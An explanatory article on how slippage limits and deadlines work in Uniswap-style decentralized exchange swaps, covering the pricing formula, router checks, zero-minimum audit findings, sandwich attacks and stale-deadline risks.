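# Slippage limits and deadlines in decentralized exchange swaps as bounded approvals

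## How a swap is quoted, signed and executed later

A trader swapping one cryptocurrency for another on a decentralized exchange attaches a slippage limit and a deadline to the trade. The slippage limit sets the smallest amount the trader will accept in return, and the deadline sets the time after which the trade can no longer happen. Traders need both because the blockchain carries out the trade after they agree to it, when the price may have moved.

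A blockchain is a record of accounts and balances that many computers maintain together, adding one block of transactions at a time. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, also runs programs called contracts, which anyone can publish or call. A decentralized exchange is a group of these contracts through which people trade tokens, with no company holding the funds or matching buyers with sellers. Each trade of one token for another is called a swap. Uniswap, which started in 2018, was the largest decentralized exchange when Adams, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Let MEV Slip*, calculated what people pay to trade on it.

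### The pool and its pricing rule

A Uniswap trader swaps tokens with a pool, rather than with another trader as on a stock exchange. The pool is a contract that holds reserves of two tokens and exchanges either one for the other at any time. Liquidity providers supply the reserves by depositing both tokens, and they share the fee that the pool takes from each swap. The price follows from the reserves by a rule that the Uniswap v2 white paper calls the "constant product formula". Under this rule, no swap may reduce the product of the two reserves, so someone who takes out token Y must put in enough of token X to keep the product from falling.

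Let x and y be the reserves, d the trader's input of X, and f the pool's fee as a fraction of that input. Only (1 − f)d counts as payment, and the rule then requires

(x + (1 − f)d) × (y − out) = x × y

which gives the output as

out = y(1 − f)d / (x + (1 − f)d)

*Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives the example of a trader who puts 10 X into a pool of 100 X and 100 Y with a 0.3% fee. After the fee, 9.97 X are exchanged, so the output is 100 × 9.97 / 109.97, or about 9.066 Y.

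The reserves are equal, so a very small trade would exchange X for Y at close to one for one, and a newcomer might expect 10 Y. The trader gets 0.934 Y less. The fee explains little of the gap: 0.3% of 10 X is 0.03 X, worth 0.03 Y at the starting rate. The other 0.904 Y is price impact, the worsening of the price that the trader's own order causes. (The split shifts slightly with the order of subtraction. A pool with no fee at all would pay 9.091 Y, only 0.025 Y more. Either way, price impact makes up about 97% of the shortfall.)

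Price impact arises because each bit of X added to the pool makes the next bit of Y more expensive. The swap begins at a rate of 1 X per Y and ends with reserves of 110 X and 90.934 Y, a rate of about 1.21 X per Y. The trader pays an average of 1.103 X per Y. All 10 X enter the pool, including the fee, so the product of the reserves grows from 10,000 to about 10,003, and the increase belongs to the liquidity providers.

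The price of a swap depends on the size of the order relative to the pool. *Swap*, a walk-through of the code of Uniswap's second version, compares two pools that both start at 4,000 USDC per ETH, ignoring the fee (USDC is a token worth about one US dollar, and ETH is Ethereum's own currency). Buying 10 ETH costs 4,004 USDC apiece from a pool that holds 10,000 ETH, but 4,444 USDC apiece from a pool that holds 100. The purchase from the smaller pool also raises the rate for the next buyer to 4,938 USDC.

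In the third version of Uniswap, liquidity providers choose a price range for their deposits, so the depth of the pool varies with the price. Adams and colleagues note that the earlier rule still applies wherever the depth stays constant. The fourth version lets the creator of a pool attach custom code that runs before and after a swap. In every version, the output depends on the state of the pool at execution.

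### From the quote to the block

Suppose the trader opens Uniswap's web page and types in 10 X. The interface reads the reserves, applies the formula and displays a quote of 9.066 Y. The quote includes the pool's fee and the expected price impact, and it would be exactly right if the swap executed on those reserves. But it may already be slightly old when it appears. The interface that Adams and colleagues studied cached its data, so some of its quotes lagged the chain by one or two blocks.

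A trader who accepts the quoted figure signs a transaction, which is an instruction to the network. The signature proves that the instruction came from the account's owner. *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's public documentation, lists the parts of a transaction: the sender's address, the address of the contract to call, a counter, the most the sender will pay in fees, and a data field that selects one of the contract's functions and supplies its arguments. For a swap with a fixed input on Uniswap v2, the arguments are the input amount, the minimum output, the sequence of tokens to trade through, the address that receives the proceeds, and the deadline.

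The transaction sent to the blockchain contains the minimum derived from the quote, but not the quote of 9.066 Y that led the trader to sign. Wallets that translate the data field into plain language therefore show the minimum. *Transactions* gives the sample wording "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH" (WETH is ETH in the form of a standard token). Without such a translation, the trader sees a string of hexadecimal digits and signs with little idea of the terms.

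Traders can also fix the output and let the input vary. The quote then shows what they will have to pay, and the signed limit is a maximum input instead of a minimum output. The swap fails if it would require more than that maximum.

The wallet broadcasts the signed transaction, which joins the mempool, the public waiting area for pending transactions. Anyone can read the transaction there, including its limits. Some of these readers are searchers, who run software that finds profitable opportunities and submits transactions to take them, according to *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, another page of the Ethereum documentation. In one such opportunity, the sandwich attack, a searcher trades just before and just after someone else's swap, worsening the victim's price and keeping the difference.

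Validators, the computers that take turns proposing the next block, can choose and order its transactions themselves. Most leave this to block builders, specialists who look for the most profitable sequence of transactions and bid to have a validator propose it. CVJ.CH's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026), a report from a Swiss trade outlet, puts the share of Ethereum blocks built this way at over 88%. This relies on MEV-Boost, software outside Ethereum's own rules, and requires validators and builders to trust the intermediaries who pass the bids along. The Glamsterdam upgrade will write the split between builders and validators into the protocol, but as of late November developers had set a date only for a test network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

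The builder decides the order of trades, and the trader has no say in it. A higher fee helps a transaction get in, but the builder doesn't have to order transactions by fee if another order earns more. Older explanations of swaps tend to leave out the builder. Uniswap's *Swaps*, for instance, still explains the order of execution by the fee each transaction offers.

The wait is usually short. In data from January to August 2023, Adams and colleagues found that roughly 90% of transactions waited less than 12 seconds, about the time between two Ethereum blocks, but the slowest 0.5% waited more than 20 blocks, or at least four minutes.

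When the swap's turn comes, the exchange's contracts compute the output afresh from the reserves of that moment. The formula is the same and x and y may be different. One small trade ahead of the trader in the 100/100 pool is enough to show the effect:

| What happens in the pool first | Reserves when the swap executes | Output for 10 X | Difference from the quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 X and 100 Y | 9.066 Y | none |
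| Someone swaps 1 X for Y | 101 X and 99.013 Y | 8.896 Y | −0.170 Y (−1.9%) |
| Someone swaps 1 Y for X | 99.013 X and 101 Y | 9.240 Y | +0.174 Y (+1.9%) |

Nobody in this table needs to have acted in bad faith. The other trader may never have seen the first one's order.

### Price impact and slippage

The differences in the last column are slippage, the gap between the quoted output and the output the trader receives. Beginners often confuse slippage with price impact. Uniswap's *Price Impact vs Price Slippage* explains the distinction: price impact comes from the trader's own order, while slippage comes from changes in the pool after the quote.

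Adams and colleagues measure price impact by comparing the quoted price with the market price, and slippage by comparing the price the trader gets with the quoted price. A trader can see the price impact before signing, and can reduce it by trading less or finding a deeper pool. Slippage isn't known until the swap executes, so the trader can only limit it in advance, usually by setting a slippage tolerance, the maximum percentage below the quote that the trader will accept.

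A swap can therefore have no slippage and still be a poor deal. In the example, a trader who receives exactly the quoted 9.066 Y still gets over 9% less than the starting rate would give. Cosmos' *understanding quote quality metrics*, a guide for developers who build swaps into their applications, warns that a large swap against a pool with little liquidity can return a bad price with low slippage, because the estimate already includes the price impact. A tight tolerance does not protect against this because it only limits how far the result can fall below the quote.

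Not all sources follow these definitions. The Cosmos guide uses "slippage" for the tolerance, and the Uniswap app labels the tolerance "Max slippage" (Uniswap, 2025). Some academic work measures slippage from the market price, so its figures include price impact. A slippage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning is intended.

The cost of slippage, price impact and network fees, relative to the amount swapped, depends heavily on the size of the swap. Adams and colleagues examined 534,198 swaps made through Uniswap's own interface in two pools. Three of the four authors were staff or fellows at Uniswap Labs, which runs the interface, and this is how they could see the quotes. In the ETH–USDC pool, swaps above $100,000 lost on average 0.11% of their value to slippage and 0.08% to price impact. For swaps below $1,000, both rounded to zero, and the network fee was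 about 2.45% of the amount. The authors caution that a few large swaps drive the slippage total. In the pool for PEPE, a volatile joke token with much less money behind it, price impact on the large swaps rose to 1.64%.

Adams and colleagues also split slippage by cause. Collision slippage comes from ordinary trades that happen to land between quote and execution, as in the table. Adversarial slippage comes from people who react to the swap itself. The difference matters for reducing slippage, but traders cannot tell which kind occurred from the amount of Y they receive.

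### When the swap fails

If the output falls below the trader's minimum, or the deadline has passed, the contract reverts the transaction, undoing every change it made. The trader still has the 10 X. There is no partial result, such as half of the X sold at an acceptable price.

The trader pays a network fee, or gas fee, whether the swap succeeds or reverts, because the network does the computation either way. According to *Gas and fees*, also from the Ethereum documentation, the fee is the amount of computation multiplied by a price per unit. That price is the sum of a base fee, which the network adjusts from block to block according to demand, and a tip for the validator. A plain transfer takes 21,000 units, fewer than a swap, so at a base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH) it costs 0.000252 ETH.

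Cyfrin's *the lifecycle of a transaction*, from a training course for contract developers, labels a transaction "reverted" if it entered a block and failed there, and "dropped" if it left the mempool without entering one. A dropped transaction costs nothing. Base's *Fees, Ordering, and Lifecycle* gives the same rule for Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. The trader pays no fee if the transaction is never included in a block, but pays if it is included, even if it reverts. But if the trader offers too low a fee, the transaction may sit in the mempool for an unpredictable time and then execute on reserves that bear little relation to the quote.

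Adams and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of swaps in the large ETH–USDC pool reverted, or failed on the blockchain. In the volatile PEPE pool, the rate was nearly 10% when trading began in April 2023 and about 3% by August. Reverts matter most to small traders because the network fee made up over 90% of the cost of a median-sized swap in the sample. A failed attempt could use up a good part of what a successful swap would have cost, without completing the trade.

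### Approving a range of results

The person approves an action based on one state of the world, but the action takes place in another. The trader saw a pool with 100 X and 100 Y. By the time the swap runs, those balances may have changed, and nobody has promised to honour the old price. Uniswap's documentation compares this to an order to buy at the market price that goes through after a delay.

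Approving only the exact result, 9.066 Y, would make swaps in a busy pool fail constantly, even when the price had moved in the trader's favour. Approving whatever the pool pays at the time is unsafe, as Uniswap's *Pricing* explains with the example of a contract that sells 10 DAI (another dollar token) at a price based only on the reserves when it runs. Somebody who sees the transaction coming can shift the reserves just beforehand, let the sale go through at a bad rate, and shift them back. The contract has no other price to check against, so it can't detect the manipulation.

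The swap therefore needs an estimate of the fair price from an outside source. According to Uniswap, a market price observed off the blockchain is enough, and in an ordinary swap the quote provides it. The quote informs the trader and is also the basis for the limit that the contract will enforce, so the limit can be no better than the quote.

The trader signs permission for a range of results during a limited time. With a minimum of 9 Y and a deadline 20 minutes away, the contract would accept two of the three outcomes in the table, 9.066 Y and 9.240 Y, and revert the swap that could return only 8.896 Y. The range has no maximum because a trader has no reason to refuse a better price. Without a deadline, the swap could execute days later, when 9 Y had become a terrible price for 10 X, and it could return almost nothing even within the minute if there were no minimum. A builder may put the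 swap at any position in any block before the deadline, and the trader has already approved any payment of 9 Y or more.

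## The minimum output: how the price limit is written and enforced

The signed transaction includes the minimum output as a whole number, and one comparison in the exchange's router contract enforces it. Uniswap v2 splits its contracts into a core, which consists of the pools, and a periphery, whose main contract is the router. The router receives the trader's instruction, works out the amounts and calls the pools. A v2 pool checks that the product of its reserves has not fallen, which protects the liquidity providers but not a trader who is getting a bad price. The router adds the slippage checks that the core omits, according to RareSkills, a site that teaches contract programming.

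### The check in the v2 router

To sell a fixed amount, the trader calls the router function `swapExactTokensForTokens`. A guide to the v2 code by Zealynx, a contract security firm, gives the names of its five arguments. For the swap of 10 X with a slippage tolerance of 0.5%, they would be:

| Argument | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `amountIn` | the exact amount to sell | 10 X |
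| `amountOutMin` | the smallest output the trader accepts | 9.0208 Y |
| `path` | the tokens to trade through, in order | X, Y |
| `to` | the account that receives the output | the trader's own |
| `deadline` | the latest time at which the swap may execute | 20 minutes after signing |

The router reads the current reserves of each pool on the path and applies the constant product formula. This gives it a list of amounts that begins with the input and ends with the final output. It then tests whether

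`amounts[amounts.length - 1] >= amountOutMin`

where the left side is the last amount in the list. If the test fails, the router reverts the transaction with the message INSUFFICIENT_OUTPUT_AMOUNT. If it succeeds, the router moves the 10 X from the trader's account to the first pool, and the pool pays out the Y.

The contract checks the minimum output before any tokens move, as Zealynx notes in a course on the same contract. A swap that fails the check therefore avoids the cost of the transfers, though the trader still pays for the computation up to that point. No other transaction can change the reserves between the calculation and the payment, because the blockchain finishes each transaction before starting the next.

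Some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer, so the recipient gets less than the pool sent and the calculated output is wrong. For these tokens, Router02, the second version of the router, has separate functions that compare the minimum output with the actual increase in the recipient's balance.

A guide from Tenderly, which makes debugging tools for contracts, includes a real failure of this kind. The transaction called `swapExactTokensForTokens` with an `amountOutMin` of 1102820622890207119 and reverted with the message above. Contracts count tokens in their smallest units, and most tokens have 18 decimal places. If this one did, the trader was asking for at least 1.1028 tokens. The number alone doesn't show the quote or the percentage the trader had chosen.

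A trader who wants a fixed amount of Y calls `swapTokensForExactTokens` instead. The router runs the formula backwards to find the required input and compares it with `amountInMax`. Buying exactly 9 Y from the pool of 100 X and 100 Y takes 9.920 X, so a tolerance of 0.5% sets `amountInMax` to 9.970 X. If someone else sells 1 X first, the same 9 Y costs 10.129 X, so the purchase fails. If the purchase succeeds, the router takes only the required X.

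RareSkills expects most individual traders to prefer exact-input swaps. Before a first swap, traders have to give the router permission to move some amount of their tokens, and with an exact input they know how much to allow. An exact-output swap fails if the price moves and the required input exceeds that permission.

### From a percentage to an amount

People choose their tolerance as a percentage, and software converts it to a token amount before they sign, so the signed transaction doesn't include the percentage. Uniswap's hosted service for developers accepts a percentage with up to two decimal places. It applies the percentage to the output token when the trader has fixed the input, and to the input token when the trader has fixed the output. Developers who build transactions on their own machines can use Uniswap's *universal-router-sdk* library, which takes a tolerance such as 50 ten-thousandths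 (0.5%) and returns the transaction's finished data field.

One common conversion multiplies the quote by (1 − s), where s is the tolerance. RareSkills uses it in an example with a quote of 50 tokens, a tolerance of 1% and a minimum of 49.5. Other software divides the quote by (1 + s). Division treats the tolerance as a limit on the price instead of the amount: if each Y may cost up to 0.5% more X than the quote implied, then 10 X must buy at least the quote divided by 1.005. For the quote of 9.0661 Y, the two methods give:

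| Tolerance | Quote × (1 − s) | Quote / (1 + s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.0208 Y | 9.0210 Y |
| 5% | 8.6128 Y | 8.6344 Y |
| 50% | 4.5331 Y | 6.0441 Y |
| 100% | 0 Y | 4.5331 Y |

At 0.5% the methods differ by about 0.0002 Y, which hardly matters. If a trader enters 100%, multiplication gives no protection, while division still guarantees half the quote. To set a maximum input, the software multiplies the quoted input by (1 + s). In RareSkills' example, a trader who expects to pay 25 tokens allows up to 25.5, a tolerance of 2%.

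Only the minimum amount reaches the chain, so the router can't check whether the limit is sensible. A minimum of 9.0208 Y is 0.5% below a quote of 9.066 Y but 10% below a quote of 10.023 Y, and the router would treat the two transactions identically. It also can't detect an interface that displays one percentage and encodes another. A trader who wants to check what they are approving has to look at the amount.

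### A minimum calculated during the swap

A contract that trades automatically needs a quote from outside to set a useful minimum. If it instead gets the current output from the router when it runs, subtracts 0.5%, and passes the result as the minimum, that limit never stops a bad trade.

Suppose someone sells 10 X into the pool just before the 10 X swap executes. The reserves become 110 X and 90.934 Y, and the next 10 X will bring only 7.557 Y, almost 17% below the original quote. If the trader signed a minimum of 9.0208 Y beforehand, the swap reverts. The automatic contract instead calculates its minimum from a quote taken after the price has moved. That quote is 7.557 Y, so the minimum is 7.519 Y and the swap goes through. This test compares the pool's price with itself, so it would also pass if the output had fallen to 1 Y.

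The minimum has to be based on a price that the person moving the pool's price can't influence, either because it was set earlier or because it comes from another source. Uniswap's *Implement a Swap* tells developers, in a sample code comment, to get `amountOutMin` from "an oracle of some kind", meaning a source that supplies a contract with outside data such as prices. When a person starts the swap, their quote is enough, and the guide recommends an on-chain oracle only where no off-chain price is available. A contract that swaps on someone's behalf can therefore often solve the problem by accepting the minimum as an argument and forwarding it unchanged.

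### Swaps through several pools

Some pairs of tokens have no pool with enough money in it, so a trader who holds X and wants Y may do better by swapping X for a widely held token Z and then Z for Y. The `path` argument lists all three tokens. The router's list of amounts has an entry for each, but the router checks only the last entry against the minimum.

Uniswap v3-style routers work the same way. SaucerSwap, another exchange with such a router, publishes the relevant code in its documentation. A loop sends each pool's output into the next pool, and then a single test compares the final amount with `amountOutMinimum`. If the amount is too small, the router reverts with the message "Too little received". The v2 router instead tests its calculated output before it moves any tokens. A revert leaves the trader with the original tokens in both designs, but a failing swap uses more computation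 when the test comes after the swaps.

Checking only the end of the route makes sense for a trader who cares only about how much Y arrives, because a better rate in one pool can make up for a poor rate in another. But a loss in any one pool can use up the whole tolerance. Suppose the first leg exchanges one dollar token for another, where the price barely moves, and the second buys something volatile. The trader sets a 3% tolerance because of the second leg, and a searcher can take most of that 3% in the first.

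Uniswap has added an optional remedy in version 2.1.1 of its Universal Router, a newer contract that can combine several kinds of swap. According to the library's instructions, a developer can supply a maximum price for each pool on the route, and the router reverts the transaction if any pool exceeds its maximum. If the developer supplies no maximum prices, the router checks only the overall limit.

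The instructions also show how easy it is to write such a limit incorrectly. They define the price as the input amount times 10¹⁸, divided by the output amount, and give a sample maximum of 1.01 × 10¹⁸ for swapping USDC into DAI. On Ethereum, USDC has 6 decimal places and DAI has 18. If the contract applies the formula to the raw amounts, as the instructions suggest, a fair one-for-one swap gives a price of about 10⁶. The sample maximum is a trillion times higher, so it would never stop a swap.

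### Price limits in Uniswap v3

The v3 router keeps the minimum output as `amountOutMinimum` and adds a different kind of limit, `sqrtPriceLimitX96`. According to Uniswap's *Single Swaps*, this limits the price to which the swap can push the pool. The value is the square root of the limit price, multiplied by 2⁹⁶ so that an integer can hold the fraction.

The marginal price, the rate for the next small amount of Y, gets worse throughout the swap. The minimum output limits the average price over the whole order. In the example, receiving at least 9.0208 Y for 10 X means paying an average of at most 1.109 X per Y. The marginal price reaches about 1.21 by the end, so the last part of the order costs well over the average even when nothing has gone wrong.

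A trader who confused the two might set the price limit at 1.109 X per Y. In a v3 pool of the same depth, the swap would then stop after selling 5.30 X for 5.02 Y, leaving 4.70 X unsold. This is an exception to the rule that a swap either completes or reverts, and it occurs only when the minimum output is low enough to allow a partial sale. If the trader had also set the usual minimum of 9.0208 Y, the whole transaction would revert because 5.02 Y is below that minimum.

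Centurion DEX's *Single Swaps*, another exchange's version of the same guide, warns that a contract using the price limit must refund any tokens the swap leaves unsold. Otherwise the remaining 4.70 X could stay in a contract with no instruction to return them. Uniswap's sample code sets the parameter to zero, which turns off the limit and ensures that the swap uses the entire input.

For an ordinary trader, the minimum output is the more useful limit because it directly sets the smallest amount they will accept. The price limit suits traders who would rather sell part of an order at a good rate than all of it at a worse one, and programs that trade until a pool reaches a target price.

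### The Universal Router and v4

Uniswap's *Comprehensive LLM Context*, a summary of the current documentation for AI systems, recommends the Universal Router as the entry point for swaps, so new applications mostly don't need to choose between the older routers. The Universal Router runs a list of commands in order within one transaction. According to Uniswap's *Technical Reference*, the commands for v2 and v3 swaps each include the usual limit: `amountOutMin` for an exact input and `amountInMax` for an exact output.

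When a transaction combines commands, a minimum in the swap command may not protect the amount the trader receives. One command, PAY_PORTION, sends a percentage of the router's token balance to another address, which lets an application collect a fee. Suppose a swap brings in 9.03 Y, which passes a minimum of 9.0208 Y, and the application then takes 0.25%. The trader receives 9.007 Y, less than the minimum in the swap command. The SWEEP command, which sends the remaining tokens to the trader, has its own minimum, `amountMin`. A developer can set it to 9.0208 Y to apply the limit to the amount left after the fee.

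A developer can also mark a command so that its failure doesn't revert the rest of the transaction. An application could split the 10 X into two orders of 5 X, each with its own minimum, and mark both. If the price in one pool has moved too far, that order fails and the other still goes through. Uniswap's *Universal Router Commands* advises following such commands with SWEEP so that no tokens are left in the router. The minimum still holds for each order, but the trader may sell only half of what they intended.

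In v4, one contract holds all the pools. It tracks what each party owes during a transaction and requires everyone to settle by the end. This ensures that traders pay for what they take, but not that they get a good price. OpenZeppelin (2024), a security firm that audited the v4 code, noted that the core has no slippage protection and relies on the periphery for it. The Universal Router again supplies the limit. In Uniswap's *Executing Multi-Hop Swaps*, a sample v4 trade from ETH through USDC to another dollar token has one `amountOutMinimum` for the whole route.

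Uniswap has kept the minimum output check outside the core in every version from v2 to v4. It describes minimum outputs, maximum inputs and deadlines as guards that integrations usually add on top of the core's own checks. A contract that calls a pool directly has none of these guards unless its developer adds them.

### Swaps sent without a minimum

The routers require a value for `amountOutMin`, but they accept zero. Every output satisfies a minimum of zero, so the check has no effect. RareSkills calls this a very common mistake, along with its counterpart for exact-output swaps, setting the maximum input so high that no price could exceed it.

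Sample code may contribute to the habit. The current edition of Uniswap's *Single Swaps* sets `amountOutMinimum` to zero to keep the example short, and warns that this is "a significant risk in production". Centurion DEX's version also uses zero and includes a similar warning. A developer who copies the code but skips the explanation gets a swap that works in testing, where nobody is trying to exploit it.

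*Solodit Checklist Explained (11)* (Hans, 2025) describes a test on a small exchange whose swap function had no minimum output. The pool held 1,000 units of each token, and a victim selling 100 units should have received about 90. An attacker who traded 200 units beforehand reduced that to 63 and gained 30 units. The fix was to add a minimum output as an argument and compare the actual output with it. This stops that particular attack, since 63 is far below any reasonable limit, but a smaller attack can still take as much as the tolerance allows. Hans therefore overstates the protection in concluding that a sandwich attack is no longer profitable.

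Auditors have found the same mistake in working systems. *Swap lacks slippage and path checks*, from the security firm Zellic, describes a module of Jarvis's Synthereum system that swapped collateral into the project's JRT token. The module called `swapExactTokensForTokens` with a minimum output of zero, next to the comment "no slippage check". Zellic recommended passing in a minimum. It also found that the module never checked whether the path ended in JRT. Without that check, even a nonzero minimum offers little protection, because it applies to whichever token comes last in the path, and 1,000 units of a worthless token would satisfy a limit meant to be 1,000 JRT. Jarvis fixed both problems.

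ZetaChain, a blockchain that passes transactions between other blockchains, swapped users' tokens to pay the network fees of these cross-chain transactions. Zellic's *No slippage limit set in Uniswap swap* found that it did so with a minimum output of zero. The deadline was 10¹⁷, which in seconds is about three billion years in the future. Zellic rated the problem medium severity and recommended letting users specify a minimum, but the ZetaChain team decided against a fix.

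The team agreed that users might overpay. But one of these swaps pays for returning a user's funds after a cross-chain transaction has failed. If that swap reverted too, ZetaChain would abort the return and refund the user on ZetaChain, and the user would need another transaction to move the money back to the original chain. The team judged this worse than some slippage. It kept the recommendation for possible later use and planned to monitor the pools' liquidity in the meantime.

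This is a reasonable concern, since a revert protects people only if they can easily try again. In an ordinary swap, the trader still has the original tokens and can ask for a new quote. In ZetaChain's case, a revert would have left people's funds in the wrong place. But this is a better reason to set a low minimum than to set it at zero. A limit 20% below a fair price would seldom block a return, and it would still prevent the worst losses. Monitoring can warn the team that a pool has become thin, but it can't stop a bad swap.

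Experienced users also send swaps without a minimum. On 30 April 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin sold 26,544 DigitalBits tokens through the v2 router. He had received the tokens unsolicited, and `amountOutMin` was zero, according to Protos' *JaredFromSubway.eth sandwich attacked Vitalik Buterin* (May 2026). A well-known sandwich bot, jaredfromsubway.eth, detected the transaction in the mempool and traded before and after it.

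Buterin received 0.00197 ETH, which Protos values at a little under $5. COINTURK NEWS, drawing on a CoinDesk analysis, values it at $4.56 but values the tokens he sold at only $3.86, which would mean that he gained from the trade. The $4.56 and $3.86 figures probably come from different price sources and can't measure his loss. Protos first reports that the bot took about two-thousandths of an ether, which matches what Buterin received, and later says that the bot gained nothing after fees.

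The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* reports that the bot committed more than $1.14 million in WETH to trade ahead of Buterin's swap. Buterin lost little because his order was small, but with the minimum set to zero, the order's size was the only limit on his possible loss.

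## The deadline: how a signed swap expires

The minimum output has no time limit of its own. While the transaction is pending, the trader's agreement to that amount lasts until the deadline, which is the last argument in the call to the v2 router.

### The check in each router

Uniswap's *Router02*, the reference page for the v2 router, defines the deadline as a Unix timestamp, which counts the seconds since the start of 1970. The trader chooses a number of minutes, and the interface adds it to the current time before the trader signs. If a trader allows 30 minutes for a swap signed at noon UTC on 7 October 2026, the deadline is 1791376200.

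Every swap function in the v2 router begins with the same test:

`require(deadline >= block.timestamp, 'UniswapV2Router: EXPIRED')`

where `block.timestamp` is the time recorded in the block that contains the transaction. If that time is later than the deadline, the router reverts with the message EXPIRED before it reads any reserves. On Ethereum, a block's timestamp follows from its place in a fixed schedule of 12-second slots, so a builder can't backdate a block to rescue an expired swap.

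The rest of the network doesn't enforce the deadline, which is only a number in the transaction's data field. An expired swap can therefore stay in the mempool. If a builder includes it, the swap will fail and the trader will still pay a network fee. The fee is only a little more than that of a plain transfer because the router stops early.

The first v3 router also requires a deadline as a field in the swap's parameters. Its successor, SwapRouter02, leaves the deadline out of its swap functions, so a developer who calls one directly gets no expiry. The source code on Etherscan, a blockchain explorer, for one deployment includes a wrapper function called `multicall`, which takes a deadline and a list of calls, checks the deadline once and then runs the calls. Another version of `multicall` takes the previous block's hash, which identifies that block, instead of a time. Its calls can run only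 in the block directly after it, which is a much stricter limit than any deadline in minutes.

The Universal Router has two versions of its `execute` function, which differ only in whether they take a deadline. Uniswap notes that the version without a deadline "will not revert based on block.timestamp". Zellic's *swapUniversalRouter*, part of an audit of the STFX trading platform, describes a contract that calls this version whenever the caller passes a deadline of zero.

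In the first v3 router, a deadline of zero has the opposite effect and makes every swap revert, because zero stands for the start of 1970 and every block is later than that. A reviewer on CodeHawks (2025), a platform where people compete to find flaws in contracts, described a project that never set its deadline variable. The programming language sets such variables to zero by default, so every swap would have reverted.

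Most traders never see how the deadline works. Uniswap's interface currently sets it to 30 minutes by default, and the trader can choose anything from one minute to three days. A change applies only to the current swap.

### Why a minimum output doesn't replace a deadline

The deadline matters even though the trader receives at least the agreed minimum whenever the swap executes. The trader agreed to that minimum because of a quote, and the market price may have moved far from the quote by the time the swap executes.

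Let q₀ be the quote, s the tolerance, and qₜ the fair output at the time of execution, meaning what the same input would then bring if nobody interfered. The minimum output is (1 − s)q₀. As a fraction of the fair output, the most the trader can lose is

1 − (1 − s)q₀ / qₜ

This is the effective tolerance. It equals s at the moment of the quote and changes with the market from then on.

Suppose a trader gets a quote of 2,000 Y and sets a tolerance of 0.5%, which gives a minimum of 1,990 Y. While the swap waits, X becomes more valuable and the fair output rises to 2,200 Y. The effective tolerance is now 1 − 1,990/2,200, or about 9.5%. A searcher can use a sandwich attack to push the trader's output down towards 1,990 Y, and the router will accept the result.

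| Fair output at execution | Effective tolerance | Most the trader can lose to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 Y | none, the swap reverts | only the network fee |
| 2,000 Y | 0.5% | 10 Y |
| 2,100 Y | 5.2% | 110 Y |
| 2,200 Y | 9.5% | 210 Y |
| 4,000 Y | about 50% | 2,010 Y |

A tighter tolerance barely helps, because even at zero the minimum would be 2,000 Y, and an attacker could still take 200 Y of the 2,200.

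If the fair output falls below 1,990 Y, the swap reverts and the trader keeps the X, though they may regret not having sold earlier. The stale limit exposes them to an attack only when the market has moved in their favour. Even then, they receive the full 2,200 Y if nobody interferes with the swap. The same holds for purchases of a fixed output, where an attacker can take more as the fair cost drops further below the signed maximum input.

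In financial terms, the trader has given away an option. Whoever controls the timing of the swap has the right, but no obligation, to buy the trader's X for about 1,990 Y at any time before the deadline. Options normally cost money, and more the longer they run and the more the price fluctuates. This one is free, and without a deadline it never expires. It allows only one attempt, though, because a transaction that has reverted in a block can't run again. Someone who wants to exploit the option therefore has to keep the swap out of every block until the price is right.

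### How a swap comes to wait

The most common reason a signed swap expires is probably a low fee. The sender of a transaction sets the most they will pay per unit of computation, and no builder may include the transaction while the base fee is above that maximum. Suppose the base fee is 10 gwei and the trader has set a maximum of 15. The base fee can rise by up to 12.5% per block, so four full blocks take it to about 16 gwei, and the swap must wait until demand falls. Uniswap's *Why did my transaction fail?* warns that a swap with a low fee limit may reach its 30-minute deadline this way. Busy periods often coincide with sharp price movements, so quotes can go stale more quickly during these waits.

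An earlier transaction from the same account can also hold up a swap. Each transaction from an account has a sequence number, and the network executes them in that order. If transaction 41 is stuck because its fee is too low, the swap in transaction 42 can't execute, however high its own fee is.

Someone may also delay a swap on purpose. RareSkills describes a block builder who holds a swap until executing it would help manipulate the price or dump tokens on the trader. Validators know in advance when they will propose blocks, and a submission on CodeHawks (2024) argues that a malicious validator could therefore hold back a swap "indefinitely".

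That is too strong for a swap in the public mempool, where every other builder can see it and earn a fee by including it. An operator with a tenth of all validators has a 10% chance of proposing the next block as well, and a 1% chance of proposing the next two. The waiting times Adams and colleagues measured also suggest that long delays are rare. Withholding is easier if the trader has sent the swap to only one builder, or if the fee is too low to interest the others.

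A low fee doesn't guarantee a long wait. In *Why do miners accept extremely low gas fees for Uniswap?*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum from when miners produced the blocks, a user reported that swaps they expected to take hours or days went through in a couple of minutes. The user wondered whether miners were profiting by trading ahead of the swaps. The post gives no figures and the explanation is a guess, but the incentive exists. A builder has little reason to include a low-fee swap until there is another way to profit from it, and attacking a swap becomes more profitable as its minimum output falls further below the fair output. A swap left pending may therefore execute just when its terms have become worst for the trader.

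### Cancelling a pending swap

The trader can't recall a signed transaction but can make it unusable. Only one transaction with a given counter number can execute, so the trader signs a second one with the same number and a higher fee. Wallets usually do this with a transfer of zero ETH to the trader's own account. Once that transfer is in a block, the swap is permanently invalid.

Until then, both are valid and either could be included first. Most nodes replace the old transaction with the new one if the new fee is high enough, typically at least 10% higher, but a builder who has already seen the swap can still include it. Cancelling also costs the network fee of a transfer, which was 0.000252 ETH at the prices used earlier. It may be worth paying this even after the deadline, because an expired swap still occupies its place in the counter and blocks everything the trader signs after it.

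Many wallets also have a button to speed up a transaction. It normally resends the same instruction with a higher fee, so the minimum output and the deadline stay the same. A trader whose quote has gone stale should instead get a new quote and sign a new swap with the old counter number, so that it replaces the first swap.

### Contracts whose deadline never expires

A contract that swaps on someone's behalf has to pass a deadline to the router, and many developers have used `block.timestamp`. The contract reads this value during execution, so the router compares the block's time with itself, and the check passes however long the transaction has waited. Adding a constant doesn't help, because `block.timestamp + 60` is always a minute after execution. A minimum output calculated during the swap also fails to protect the user, because it is based on the price at execution.

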